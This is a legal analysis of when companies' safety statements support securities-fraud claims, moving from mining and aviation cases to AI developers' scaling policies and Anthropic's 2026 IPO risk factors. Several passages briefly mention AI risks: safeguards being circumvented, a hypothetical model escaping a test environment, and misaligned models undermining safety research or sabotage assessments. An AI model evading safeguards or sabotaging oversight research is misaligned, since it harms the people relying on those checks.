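*Disasters and Disclosures* (Langevoort, 2019) uses the Vale and BHP cases as a striking example of judicial inconsistency. Vale's officials had said that "we seek nothing less than zero harm", and BHP's had said that the health and safety of its people "must come first". Langevoort, a Georgetown law professor, finds the two companies' language "comparably soft". The judge in Vale's case called such statements puffery, but the judge in BHP's case let investors sue.

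In *In re BHP Billiton Ltd. Securities Litigation* (2017), Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald relied partly on how often BHP had allegedly stated its commitment to safety. By BHP's own count, the complaint listed 25 such statements, and she wrote that the company had allegedly made them "over and over and over". Some might have been too general in isolation, but BHP had put the subject "at issue". She also cited BHP's warnings to investors that accidents, including uncontrolled leaks from dams like Fundão, could damage the business, which undercut any argument that investors didn't care about safety.

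The allegations about the dam were strong. In 2014 its original designer found cracks that he thought were the beginning of a rupture. When he later asked for the results of the stability tests he had recommended, he heard that they had been lost when a hard drive burned out. Samarco's board, which included BHP executives, had rejected a $1.5 million emergency plan in 2009 as too expensive.

Differences between the companies' statements partly reconcile the rulings. Buchwald had read the Vale decision and thought BHP's statements were "significantly more specific". BHP had claimed, for instance, to carry out annual assessments "to verify that critical controls are effective in managing each material risk". A court can check whether those assessments took place and what they covered. The companies had also used the word "we" differently. Vale's annual reports defined it as Vale and its consolidated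 subsidiaries. BHP left it undefined and described Samarco as one of "our operations", so investors could reasonably think that BHP's safety claims covered the dam.

Vale (2017) announced that the court had dismissed most of the claims, leaving those based on some statements about risk mitigation in two sustainability reports and a few about its responsibility for the collapse. But the investors' lawyers, in BLB&G's *In re Vale S.A. Securities Litigation*, describe the same ruling as denying Vale's motion "in large part". They quote Vale's statement that it had "risk management programs and procedures in place to mitigate" the risk of accidents. Claims about existing safety systems therefore survived against both companies.

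The remaining inconsistency among judges is mostly about slogans. Buchwald allowed a claim based on BHP's "relentless focus on the health and safety of our people", which most of the judges discussed so far would have called puffery. Vale settled for $25 million in 2020, and Robbins Geller, which represented BHP's investors, reported a $50 million recovery.

### The Brumadinho cases

Another Vale dam in Minas Gerais collapsed at Brumadinho in January 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC sued Vale in 2022. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the SEC alleged that Vale knew the dam did not meet internationally recognized safety standards. Vale had nevertheless claimed to follow the "strictest international practices" in evaluating dam safety and stated that 100% of its dams were certified stable. The case settled in 2023 for about $56 million, so no court decided whether Vale had committed fraud.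 But the SEC had challenged statements it could check against a recognized standard and the dams' certificates.

Private investors in the Brumadinho case had more success with claims based on slogans. In May 2020 a federal court in New York refused to dismiss their suit. K&L Gates's *Vale's ESG Disclosures Lead to Regulatory and Shareholder Litigation* (2022) explains that the court held Vale had put safety and sustainability "at issue" by emphasizing them so often. Even the statement that "sustainability is part of the core business" was potentially actionable. The suit was still pending in March 2026, when Judge Eric Komitee refused to decertify the class, according to Kaplan Fox's *Vale S.A.*

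### Boeing, Peabody, Anadarko and BP's pipelines

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investors sued in Chicago, and in 2022 the judge let part of their case proceed. That year Boeing also paid $200 million to settle SEC charges, which covered a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Although the phrase sounds like puffery, the SEC alleged that Boeing already knew part of the flight-control system posed a safety problem when it issued the release after the first crash. Investors sued again in 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, over what Boeing had said about safety since the crashes. That suit also survived a motion to dismiss.

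Judge Castel let investors sue Peabody over its statements about a fire that stopped production at an Australian coal mine for more than a year (*In re Peabody Energy Corp. Securities Litigation*, 2022). He rejected claims over the other challenged statements because they were puffery, protected predictions or opinions, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022).

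Investors have had mixed results when suing over companies' claims of compliance. *Reese v. Malone* (2014) followed oil spills from BP's corroded pipelines in Alaska. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue over a statement in BP's annual report that management believed the company complied with environmental law in all material respects. In 2018, a Texas judge dismissed a suit by investors in the oil company Anadarko over its statements about meeting safety standards, though she let them try again, as reported in Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action*.

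### How far the pattern holds

Most of these results fit a pattern in which investors can often sue over a company's claims about what its safety system covers, whether the system is in place and whether the company complies with a standard, but mostly can't sue over statements of its values and aspirations.

The pattern is least reliable for statements about compliance. Besides Anadarko's win, Buchwald dismissed claims over three BHP statements about its commitment to obeying local laws, calling them too aspirational. The wording explains some of the difference. "We comply" is a factual claim, but "we are committed to complying" states an aim that a company may sincerely hold even while breaking the rules.

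A claim about an existing system can also be too vague to support liability. In another New York suit, investors challenged an iron ore mining company's broad claims that its disclosure controls were effective. The court held that these claims were puffery because the company had not described which procedures were effective or how they operated, according to A&O Shearman's *Eastern District of New York Narrows Opt-Out Securities Suit*. An AI developer that writes only that its safeguards are "effective" might escape liability for the same reason.

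Claims based on safety slogans survived against BHP, and against Vale after Brumadinho, but those cases are exceptions. Both courts relied on how often the company had repeated its slogans. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from both courts, was stricter about slogans in *Norfolk Southern*. That order is not binding, so a trial judge could still follow Buchwald, but an investor relying only on a frequently repeated slogan would have a weak case in that circuit.

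### Credibility and a sliding scale

Langevoort attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear general duty for companies to disclose serious risks, even material ones. In fraud suits, courts usually find such a duty only once a company has said enough to raise the subject of that kind of risk, so the parties argue over what he calls "wordplay". He thinks judges could make the results more coherent by considering how words matter to investors and how credible the managers are.

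Credibility helps explain the BP case. Hayward had made safety reform his personal mission after Texas City, which gave investors a reason to listen to him, and Ellison treated his claims more seriously than Inglis's. Credibility could matter for AI too, because a vague assurance from a developer with a reputation for caution may persuade investors who would ignore the same assurance from a rival without that reputation.

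But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has little evidence of how far investors trusted a particular executive. A credibility test could also favor companies with poor reputations, which could argue that nobody believed them. Langevoort himself asks whether even a more thoughtful reading of companies' words should matter so much, or whether the duty to disclose needs a thorough overhaul.

Under a sliding scale of specificity, courts would still focus on a statement's wording but would not draw a sharp line between puffery and fact. The vaguer the statement, the more an investor would have to show about its context, such as how often the company repeated it, what contrary facts it knew and how important the subject was to its business. An investor would need little such evidence to challenge BP's claim to have finished the change to OMS in the Gulf in 2008. Challenging BHP's "relentless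 focus" would take a lot, though the 25 statements and the warnings about the dam might be enough.

This is close to what Buchwald did, and it would make it harder for companies to deliberately deceive people with slogans. It would also make outcomes less predictable. After a disaster, investors can usually find some earlier warning that the company received, so judges would find it harder to dismiss weak suits early. A logical objection is that what a company knew is evidence of scienter but doesn't make a vague sentence more informative to the reader. The Second Circuit relied on a similar point in *Norfolk Southern*.

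Neither idea would have changed the outcome of the claims against BP that failed because investors could not connect a specific statement to an executive with scienter. When a company publishes a precise but false safety statement in an unsigned report, investors have to work out who was responsible for it, usually before they have any right to see the company's internal records.

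## Promises, opinions and half-truths: when "we will" misleads

Most of the claims that survived against BP and BHP were about safety systems the companies said they already had. AI developers' policies consist largely of promises, which are harder to attack as false. An announcement of a plan is true if the company has that plan at the time, even if it later drops it. A deception claim requires a statement that was untrue or misleading when the company made it. A promise can meet that test if the company never meant to keep it, implied something false about the present, or left out an obstacle it knew about.

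### Promises the speaker never meant to keep

In 1992 a Hong Kong company called Wharf was bidding for a cable television license with help from United International Holdings, a Colorado company that knew the cable business. United said it would continue only if it got an enforceable right to invest. One of Wharf's managing directors, Stephen Ng, then orally granted United an option to buy 10% of the future system. Wharf won the license, United raised $66 million for its share, and Wharf refused to sell.

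Those facts alone would have given United an ordinary contract claim. But Wharf's internal papers suggested that it had never intended to honor the option. A few weeks before the grant, Ng wrote a memo explaining what United wanted, and Wharf's chairman replied on it by hand, "No, no, no, we don't accept that." A jury awarded United $67 million in compensation and $58.5 million in punitive damages under state law.

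The Supreme Court held in *The Wharf (Holdings) Ltd. v. United International Holdings* (2001) that selling an option while secretly planning not to honor it is securities fraud. Such a sale is misleading because a buyer normally presumes good faith. Wharf objected that investors would start presenting every broken contract as securities fraud. The Court answered that United was complaining about more than a broken promise, since it claimed that Wharf had secretly intended from the beginning not to honor the option.

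Loewenstein (2001), in *The Wharf (Holdings) Ltd. v. United International Holdings, Inc.*, says the ruling, on its face, restates long-standing and uncontroversial principles. Proving that a company never meant to keep its promise is harder. In September 1993 Ng wrote to a colleague, "How do we get out?", but a company that had honestly changed its mind might write the same thing. The chairman's note was more damaging because it came before the promise. Someone suing an AI developer over an abandoned safety promise would need similar evidence, and few companies put such intentions in writing.

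### Promises that sound like reports

The Ninth Circuit considered a different theory in *Reese v. BP Exploration (Alaska)* (2011), an earlier ruling on the pipeline spills behind *Reese v. Malone*. BP had promised in a royalty agreement to run its Prudhoe Bay field as "a reasonable and prudent operator". A trust that distributed the royalties filed the agreement with the SEC repeatedly. BP later admitted in a criminal plea that it had known sediment was building up in its pipelines and had not cleaned it out. Investors argued that each filing amounted to a public statement that BP was operating prudently at the time.

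The court disagreed because BP had promised future conduct and had not certified that it was complying, as Posner (2011) explains in *9th Circuit Holds Forward-Looking Promise in SEC-Filed Agreement no Basis*. The trust had attached the agreement to meet its own reporting duties, so a reasonable investor would take the filing as a statement of the trust's rights. The investors also did not claim that BP never meant to comply, whereas United had made that kind of claim. But the judges said that repeatedly filing a promise could "conceivably" turn it into a claim about the present if it created a false impression of how things stood.

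Investors did better in *Reese v. Malone* because they challenged a statement about the present. An AI developer could easily move from a promise to such a statement. "We will test every model before release" is a promise, but if the developer announces that it released a new model "in line with our safety policy", it is making a factual claim about that model. Scaling policies may also get less protection under *Reese* than BP's agreement did, because developers write these policies for the public to read.

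The SEC has been stricter about contract terms that companies publish. In a report on the Titan Corporation, it argued that investors could read a published contractual representation as a statement of fact, even though Titan had made it only to the other party. In Posner's reading, a company that publishes such a term must make sure it is accurate, or else correct or disclaim it. But Titan's term concerned its compliance with an anti-bribery law, so it was closer to a claim about the present than BP's promise was.

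### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Companies often hedge by writing "we believe". The Supreme Court explained what protection those words give a company in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, sold shares with a registration statement that said "We believe our contract arrangements [...] are in compliance with applicable federal and state laws." The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11.

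Suppose an AI developer writes in its registration statement, "We believe our safeguards are adequate." Criminals later get past the safeguards and use the model in a serious attack. Under *Omnicare*, the attack alone would not make the sentence false. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, compared "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". The second speaker admits she might be wrong, so her statement remains true even if the coffee is cold.

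However, she might be lying about what she thinks. If the developer's chief executive had told the board a week earlier that the safeguards were failing, the sentence would misstate a fact about what the company believed. But Kagan wrote that a speaker who disbelieves her own statement and turns out to be right would not be liable under Section 11.

An opinion can also contain a separate factual claim. Kagan's example was a chief executive who believes her company's televisions have the best resolution "because we use a patented technology". If the company has no such technology, she has made a false statement even if her belief is sincere. The AI developer would run the same risk by writing, "We believe our safeguards are adequate because an outside laboratory tested them in June." An investor could check whether that test took place.

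The most important part of *Omnicare* for AI safety concerns what a company leaves out about the basis for its opinion. A reader who sees "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a registration statement will probably assume that the company asked a lawyer. If it didn't, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence can mislead even if the company sincerely believes it. The AI developer's sentence could mislead in the same way if nobody had tested the safeguards, or if the company had kept quiet about a report from outside testers that the safeguards were easy to defeat.

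The company does not have to disclose every doubt. Kagan imagined a junior lawyer who objects to a practice that six senior colleagues have approved. Leaving out his objection would not be misleading, even if he was right. Likewise, the developer could probably leave out one unhappy tester among seven, unless that tester was the only one who had examined the part that failed. Readers also assume that a more specific opinion has more work behind it. "We believe our safeguards block 95% of attacks" suggests a careful test, whereas calling them "adequate" might rest on very little.

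Investors must also read the opinion alongside its surrounding warnings. To sue, they must identify the particular fact that the company left out, which Kagan called "no small task". Alleging that the company had no reasonable grounds for its belief isn't enough. The pension funds' strongest example of such an omission was a lawyer's warning that one contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether omitting that warning, or anything like it, had made Omnicare's opinion misleading.

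Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it is wrong, but he thought his colleagues read too much into opinions. He argued that someone who relies on an expert assumes only that the expert did as much checking as the expert thought necessary. His objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, where specialists still disagree about how much testing is enough. But under Kagan's approach, industry customs matter, so investors could reasonably infer more from the word "adequate" as testing before release becomes standard.

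Appeals courts have since also applied *Omnicare* to fraud suits. But a judge might call the word "adequate" puffery before reaching any of these questions.

### Silence and half-truths

A half-truth is a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court distinguished it from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned storage terminals that handled, among other things, a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. An SEC rule requires companies to disclose known trends, and Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by not discussing the threat to its business.

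All nine justices rejected that theory. The relevant part of Rule 10b-5 prohibits leaving out facts that are needed to keep "statements made" from being misleading. An investor must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading, even when another rule required the company to disclose the missing fact. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and Section 11 does cover the omission of facts that a registration statement must contain. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* says this difference between Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 helped persuade the Court.

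Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with biological weapons. If the developer has never discussed the subject, its silence cannot support this kind of fraud claim. An announcement that the model "passed our tests for misuse in cyberattacks" might still be too narrow to make the omission misleading. "Our model passed its safety tests" would be much riskier because a reader would assume that the tests covered biological weapons.

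A promise can also be a half-truth. If a developer promises an independent audit by June, knowing that every qualified auditor has refused the job, the promise misleads people about its chances, even if the developer honestly hopes to find one. How much of the difficulty it must disclose is uncertain, partly because the Court did not decide when an omission makes a statement misleading, as the National Law Review's *US Supreme Court Holds Pure Omissions Are Not Actionable* points out.

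In *The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, the plaintiffs' law firm Labaton warns that the ruling may encourage companies to stay silent about troubling subjects. Investors might then have to depend on analysts to ask pointed questions. AI developers have the same incentive, but those that want to be known for safety would find it hard to stay silent about it.

### When a true statement becomes untrue

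Courts distinguish between correcting a statement and updating it. A duty to correct arises when a company learns that a statement was false when it made it. If a developer announces that its model passed a test and later discovers a scoring error, many courts would require it to tell investors. A duty to update would apply when later events make a true statement misleading, but courts disagree about whether this duty exists.

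The Seventh Circuit, in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), accepted a duty to correct but rejected a duty to update, reasoning that courts should judge a statement by the facts at the time the company made it. The Third Circuit was more sympathetic to investors in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry, then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would take its debt well above the guideline. The court held that a jury could find Quaker should have told investors that the guideline no longer described its plans.

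The company in *In re Time Warner* (1993) had told investors it was looking for partners to help reduce its debt. It was also considering a new share offering, which would dilute existing shareholders. The Second Circuit held that a company that announces a goal and how it intends to reach it may have to disclose an alternative once it is actively and seriously considering one, but not when someone merely suggests one in passing at a meeting.

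*Macquarie* gives companies a new argument against a duty to update, since failing to follow up on an old statement looks like silence. Investors can reply that the old statement is still a "statement made" and that the company's silence has made it misleading. If the company repeats the statement after circumstances have changed, investors avoid this dispute, because a court can judge the statement by what was true when it was repeated.

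### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a real case for applying these rules. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) used firmer wording. The company dropped the general promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

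| Subject | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" them unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", if a new model needs that standard | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them |
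| Future safeguards | Stricter standards required at higher capability levels, many of them still undefined | A published roadmap of goals that "are not hard commitments" |

The old promise was always conditional. Williams and Freund trace its "escape clause" through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it broadened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also revise the policy itself.

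When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons for the change: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment, because finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company to stop. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below the threshold, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is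 responsible for that".

For some critics, that impression was the main problem. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". One employee the commenter had quoted replied that he had been describing what the policy required at the time, not whether Anthropic might change it. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, rewrites the promise a week later and then shares them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

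Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still thought the change made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

### What a claimant would have to show

Anthropic withdrew the promise, which is different from breaking it. In Karnofsky's opinion, it had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system when the policy changed. Its shares were not publicly traded at the time, so only someone who had bought them privately could bring a securities claim. That buyer could not use the presumption of reliance from *Basic v. Levinson* and would have to show that the promise influenced the purchase. People who relied on the promise without buying shares would need other kinds of claim.

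Anyone bringing a claim over the 2023 promise would have to show that Anthropic never meant to pause, or that it knew of something that made the promise misleading. The public evidence for this is weak. Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He now writes that voluntary pauses were not a core goal, and that he already doubted whether companies could protect their models from state-backed thieves if AI advanced very quickly. But he did not work at Anthropic then, so his doubts are not evidence of what its leaders intended.

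Anthropic's later conduct also suggests it took the policy seriously. In October 2024 it disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished some evaluations three days late. In May 2025 it switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without being sure its new model needed them. But the same month, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, which gives critics some reason to say it adjusted requirements when they became inconvenient. That is still much weaker evidence of insincerity than the chairman's note in *Wharf*.

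The year before the change is more promising for a claimant. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, and on 31 March Anthropic published version 2.1, which repeated the old commitment. But one employee's proposal, even from someone in an important job, does not show that the company had abandoned its plans, just as the junior lawyer's doubts in Kagan's example did not undermine the company's opinion. A claimant would need board papers, drafts or messages showing when Anthropic's leaders began seriously considering the change, and a public statement after that date that repeated the old promise. A court that recognizes a duty to update might not require the later statement.

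*Omnicare* applies especially well to a sentence in version 2.1, from March 2025, about the safeguards Anthropic would require. Anthropic wrote, "We believe these safeguards are achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". A year later, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. If Anthropic's security staff had already told its leaders this in March 2025, the sentence may have left out an important fact about the basis for Anthropic's belief. Anthropic could answer that it gave no date, that "sufficient investment" was a real condition, and that it had not yet specified the highest safeguards.

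A claimant might also cite Anthropic's statement on 10 February 2026 that "our RSP requires" it to make a written case about the risks of misaligned models once they crossed a certain research threshold. The statement was literally true, but version 3.0 dropped the requirement two weeks later. If the company had already settled on the new text, a reader deciding that week whether to buy shares could fairly complain of a half-truth.

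The rest of the statement would make it harder to show that the omission mattered. Anthropic had determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. A claimant could attack the determination by pointing to the pressure Karnofsky described. But Anthropic had warned readers that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Such warnings count in the company's favor under *Omnicare*.

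After 24 February 2026, nobody who had read the announcement could reasonably rely on the old promise. To claim deception, a later buyer would need a new false statement, such as a salesperson's assurance that Anthropic still had to pause. The company's explanation for the change could also be deceptive if it did not believe the reasons it gave. Its emphasis varied. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider, while Karnofsky put the old policy's design flaws first. But these reasons are compatible, so the difference is poor evidence of a lie.

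Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the escape clause if needed, an option Karnofsky considered and rejected. If its leaders no longer expected to pause, that would have been legally riskier, because each new version of the policy would have repeated a promise they did not intend to keep. Internal papers like Wharf's could then have become evidence of fraud.

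## Cautionary language and the safe harbor for forward-looking statements

Investors who can show that a safety plan misled them may still lose, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor that shields certain forward-looking statements from private securities suits. Congress included it because legislators feared that companies would stop publishing forecasts if every missed forecast led to a lawsuit. The safe harbor could cover many AI safety commitments, since most of them concern the future. But it has large exclusions, and one of them applied to Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026.

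### What counts as forward-looking

The U.S. Code's definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial projections, "the plans and objectives of management for future operations", and the assumptions behind them. It includes plans for a company's products, so "We will test every model before release" is probably forward-looking. The safe harbor doesn't protect "we tested this model before release", because that statement reports a past event.

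Some statements are hard to classify as either forecasts or claims about the present. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), investors sued because Tesla had said in 2017 that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. They argued that this described the current state of the factory, which was far behind. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that any announced goal implies that present conditions allow it. But in *In re Quality Systems* (2017), the same court had held that the safe harbor does not cover a claim about the present just because it accompanies a forecast. Suppose an AI developer writes that it has installed half of its new security controls and is on track to install the rest by June. If it has installed none, investors could sue over the first claim even if the safe harbor covers the second.

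The definition also includes reports by outside reviewers the company hires, to the extent that they assess its forward-looking statements. An auditor hired under the White House Accord might therefore get some protection for an opinion that a developer's safety plan is realistic, but would get none for a finding that the controls worked last year.

### Two ways to qualify

A company can qualify through its warnings or through what its executives knew. Under the warning route, it must identify the statement as forward-looking and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the results differ. Under the knowledge route, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If they sue the company, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with that knowledge. Recklessness,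 which is enough for most fraud suits, isn't enough here. (The safe harbor also covers immaterial statements, but those could not support a claim anyway.)

Suppose a listed developer announces in March that an outside laboratory will test its next model before release. In September it releases the model untested.

If the March announcement warned that only two laboratories could run the tests and that neither had signed a contract, the warning route would probably protect the company. If it said only that "plans may change", the company would need the knowledge route. That route would protect the company even if its chief executive had ignored several emails saying that no laboratory was available, though ignoring them might be reckless. The company would lose this protection if she had already canceled the tests when she approved the announcement. If only a junior researcher knew about the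 cancellation, investors would have the same trouble they had with BP's unsigned reports.

For a spoken promise to qualify for the safe harbor, an executive describing safety plans on an earnings call must say that the statement is forward-looking, that results could differ materially, and where listeners can find the written warnings. If the executive leaves this out, as most people do on podcasts, the company would have to rely on the knowledge route.

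The safe harbor does not create a duty to update a forecast, or settle the disagreement among appeals courts about whether other parts of securities law impose one.

### The Taj Mahal bonds

Judges developed a similar protection, called "bespeaks caution", before Congress acted. It remains important because it does not exclude initial public offerings.

The best-known case is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993). In 1988, Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds to finish the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, they said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay the debt. When it didn't, bondholders sued. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because the prospectus accompanied this prediction with specific warnings that the casino was unfinished, that it had no operating history, and that nobody had experience running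 one of that size in Atlantic City.

Judge Edward Becker explained that good warnings can make an optimistic prediction immaterial, since a reasonable investor reads the two together. The warnings had to be "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections" that the investors challenged, so a general statement that investments are risky would not usually be enough.

The "bespeaks caution" doctrine does not protect false statements about the present. In a 1996 case over Prudential's investment partnerships, a New York judge compared a company that conceals a known danger to a hiker who warns his companion of a possible ditch when he is nearly certain the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

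### Can a warning protect a lie?

Because Congress joined the two routes with "or", a literal reading lets a company that gives good warnings win even if its chief executive knew the prediction was false. The Eleventh Circuit read the statute this way in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), and other appeals courts have agreed that a speaker's state of mind is irrelevant under the warning route. The congressional committee that settled the final text also told courts not to examine state of mind under that route.

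Some trial judges have resisted, arguing that a warning cannot be "meaningful" if it describes failure as a possibility when the speaker knows that failure is certain. President Clinton raised a related objection when he vetoed the bill. He complained that the committee's explanation weakened the requirement for warnings, but Congress overrode the veto.

The literal reading seems grammatically right, and it has a practical purpose. If investors could overcome any warning by alleging that the company lied, a company would seldom get a case dismissed before discovery. But the literal reading may let some deliberate liars escape liability. How many escape depends on how strictly judges interpret "meaningful". A developer that has secretly canceled an audit would find it hard to write an honest, specific warning about the audit without revealing the cancellation.

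### Why warnings fail

Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, observes that many companies struggle to draft suitable language and that the available defenses are not always interchangeable.

Companies commonly fail to update their warnings as their risks change. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), Baxter, a medical supplier, had predicted strong growth for 2002 but missed its targets, and its share price fell from $43 to $32. Investors said that Baxter already knew about trouble at several of its businesses, including a failed batch of products worth more than $10 million. Its warnings were fairly specific, but they had not changed. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a company need not predict the exact problem that later occurs but must identify the main risks it faces. He couldn't tell whether Baxter had done so without seeing its internal records.

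The *Asher* ruling alarmed companies because it meant a judge might be unable to approve their warnings at the start of a case. About two years later, a lawyer at Paul Weiss wrote that the safe harbor had not collapsed as feared. He expected courts to confine *Asher* to narrow circumstances.

American Express made a similar mistake with its warnings but still won. After losing money on risky debt in early 2001, it told investors in May that it expected much smaller losses for the rest of the year. In July it announced an $826 million charge. The Second Circuit held in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010) that the company's warning about "potential deterioration" in the market was too vague, partly because the company had used the same language as conditions worsened. The safe harbor protected the company anyway because the investors had not adequately alleged that executives knew the May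 prediction was false. The judges also asked Congress to clarify whether a warning can protect a company that leaves out a major risk it knows about.

In *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), investors alleged that Harman, which sold navigation devices for cars, forecast strong sales while its older models were piling up unsold in Europe. The D.C. Circuit let the suit proceed. It held that general warnings about competition and new technology were misleading, and so not meaningful, if the company already knew that its inventory was becoming obsolete and did not say so.

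An AI developer might copy the same paragraph about "novel risks" from one annual report to the next. If its testers have since learned that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, repeating last year's warning that models "may develop dangerous capabilities" would give investors little idea of what the company knows.

### Risks that have already happened

A warning can be a false statement if it presents a past event as a possibility. In spring 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed the private data of up to half a million users over three years. An internal memo warned executives that disclosure would bring regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then stated in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed since an earlier report, which had warned that privacy failures could happen and could harm the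 business. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue over the quarterly reports, since a reader might conclude that no such failure had occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not happened yet. The majority held that the warning could still be misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling and heard argument in November 2024, but dismissed the case later that month without deciding it.

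Other courts are less demanding. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a case about food safety at KFC restaurants in China, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present. That is sometimes true, since nobody who reads that "employees may make mistakes" believes that none has made one. The Ninth Circuit's view is more persuasive when the past event is serious and specific, such as a model escaping from a test environment. It also matters more for AI, because that court hears federal appeals from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

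### Who cannot use the safe harbor

The statute protects a company only if it already has to file regular reports with the SEC when it makes the statement. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have filed these reports for years. A developer with only private investors generally does not have to file them, so the safe harbor does not protect it from a private shareholder's fraud suit, however carefully it words its scaling policy.

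Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company selling shares for the first time knows far more about itself than the market does, and analysts have no earlier reports to check its forecasts against. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, which governs suits over a prospectus, has the same exclusion.

A company can also lose the safe harbor for statements about its business if a court or agency, in a case brought by the government, finds that it violated the securities laws' antifraud rules or orders it not to violate them again. The loss lasts three years unless the SEC grants an exception. An SEC order over one false safety claim could therefore also remove protection from a developer's revenue forecasts.

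The safe harbor applies only to private suits under the federal securities laws. The SEC can challenge a forecast even if the safe harbor protects it from investor suits, though the agency must still prove the underlying violation. The safe harbor is also no defense against the FTC or a customer suing for breach of contract.

### Anthropic's 94 pages of warnings

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October 2026, after submitting a confidential draft in June. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

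The most extreme warning was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic attributed this concern to people "within our organization" and to other researchers, regulators and policymakers (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Mills reported that Anthropic also wrote that its capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and implement safety measures. Anthropic also warned that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. It added that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

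Several warnings described things that had already happened, as a careful lawyer would recommend after the Alphabet and Facebook rulings. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also said its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

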